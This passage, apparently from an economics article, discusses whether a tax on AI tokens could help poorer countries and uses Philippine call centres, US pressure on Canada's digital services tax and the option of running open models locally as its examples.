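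Democracies have a mixed record of sharing gains with foreigners. Rich democracies bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and by September 2021 only a few percent of people in low-income countries had received a dose. But the United States has paid for an HIV programme that, by the US government's estimate, has saved about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa. That aid depended on the choices of American politicians, and the administration that took office in 2025 cut foreign aid heavily.

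A token tax is attractive to these countries because it raises money wherever people use AI. It would do less for a country whose exports AI replaces. The Philippines has more than 1.5 million people working in call centres and similar services, mostly for foreign companies. If an American bank replaces its Filipino agents with a chatbot, the bank buys the tokens in the United States. The Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, and has no token purchases to tax in their place.

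Irwin and his co-authors recognise that the United States or China could also block such taxes. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In January 2026, more than 140 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of a global minimum tax, but each can still tax the profits those companies report in its territory.

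The three researchers propose that countries act in groups, because a market as large as the European Union is harder to threaten than Canada. The only other leverage smaller countries have is the option of using open models instead. The best of those, mostly Chinese, are only months behind the leading models, and a government can run one on its own computers without anyone's permission. That protects a country's access to AI better than its income, since its call centre jobs could disappear either way.
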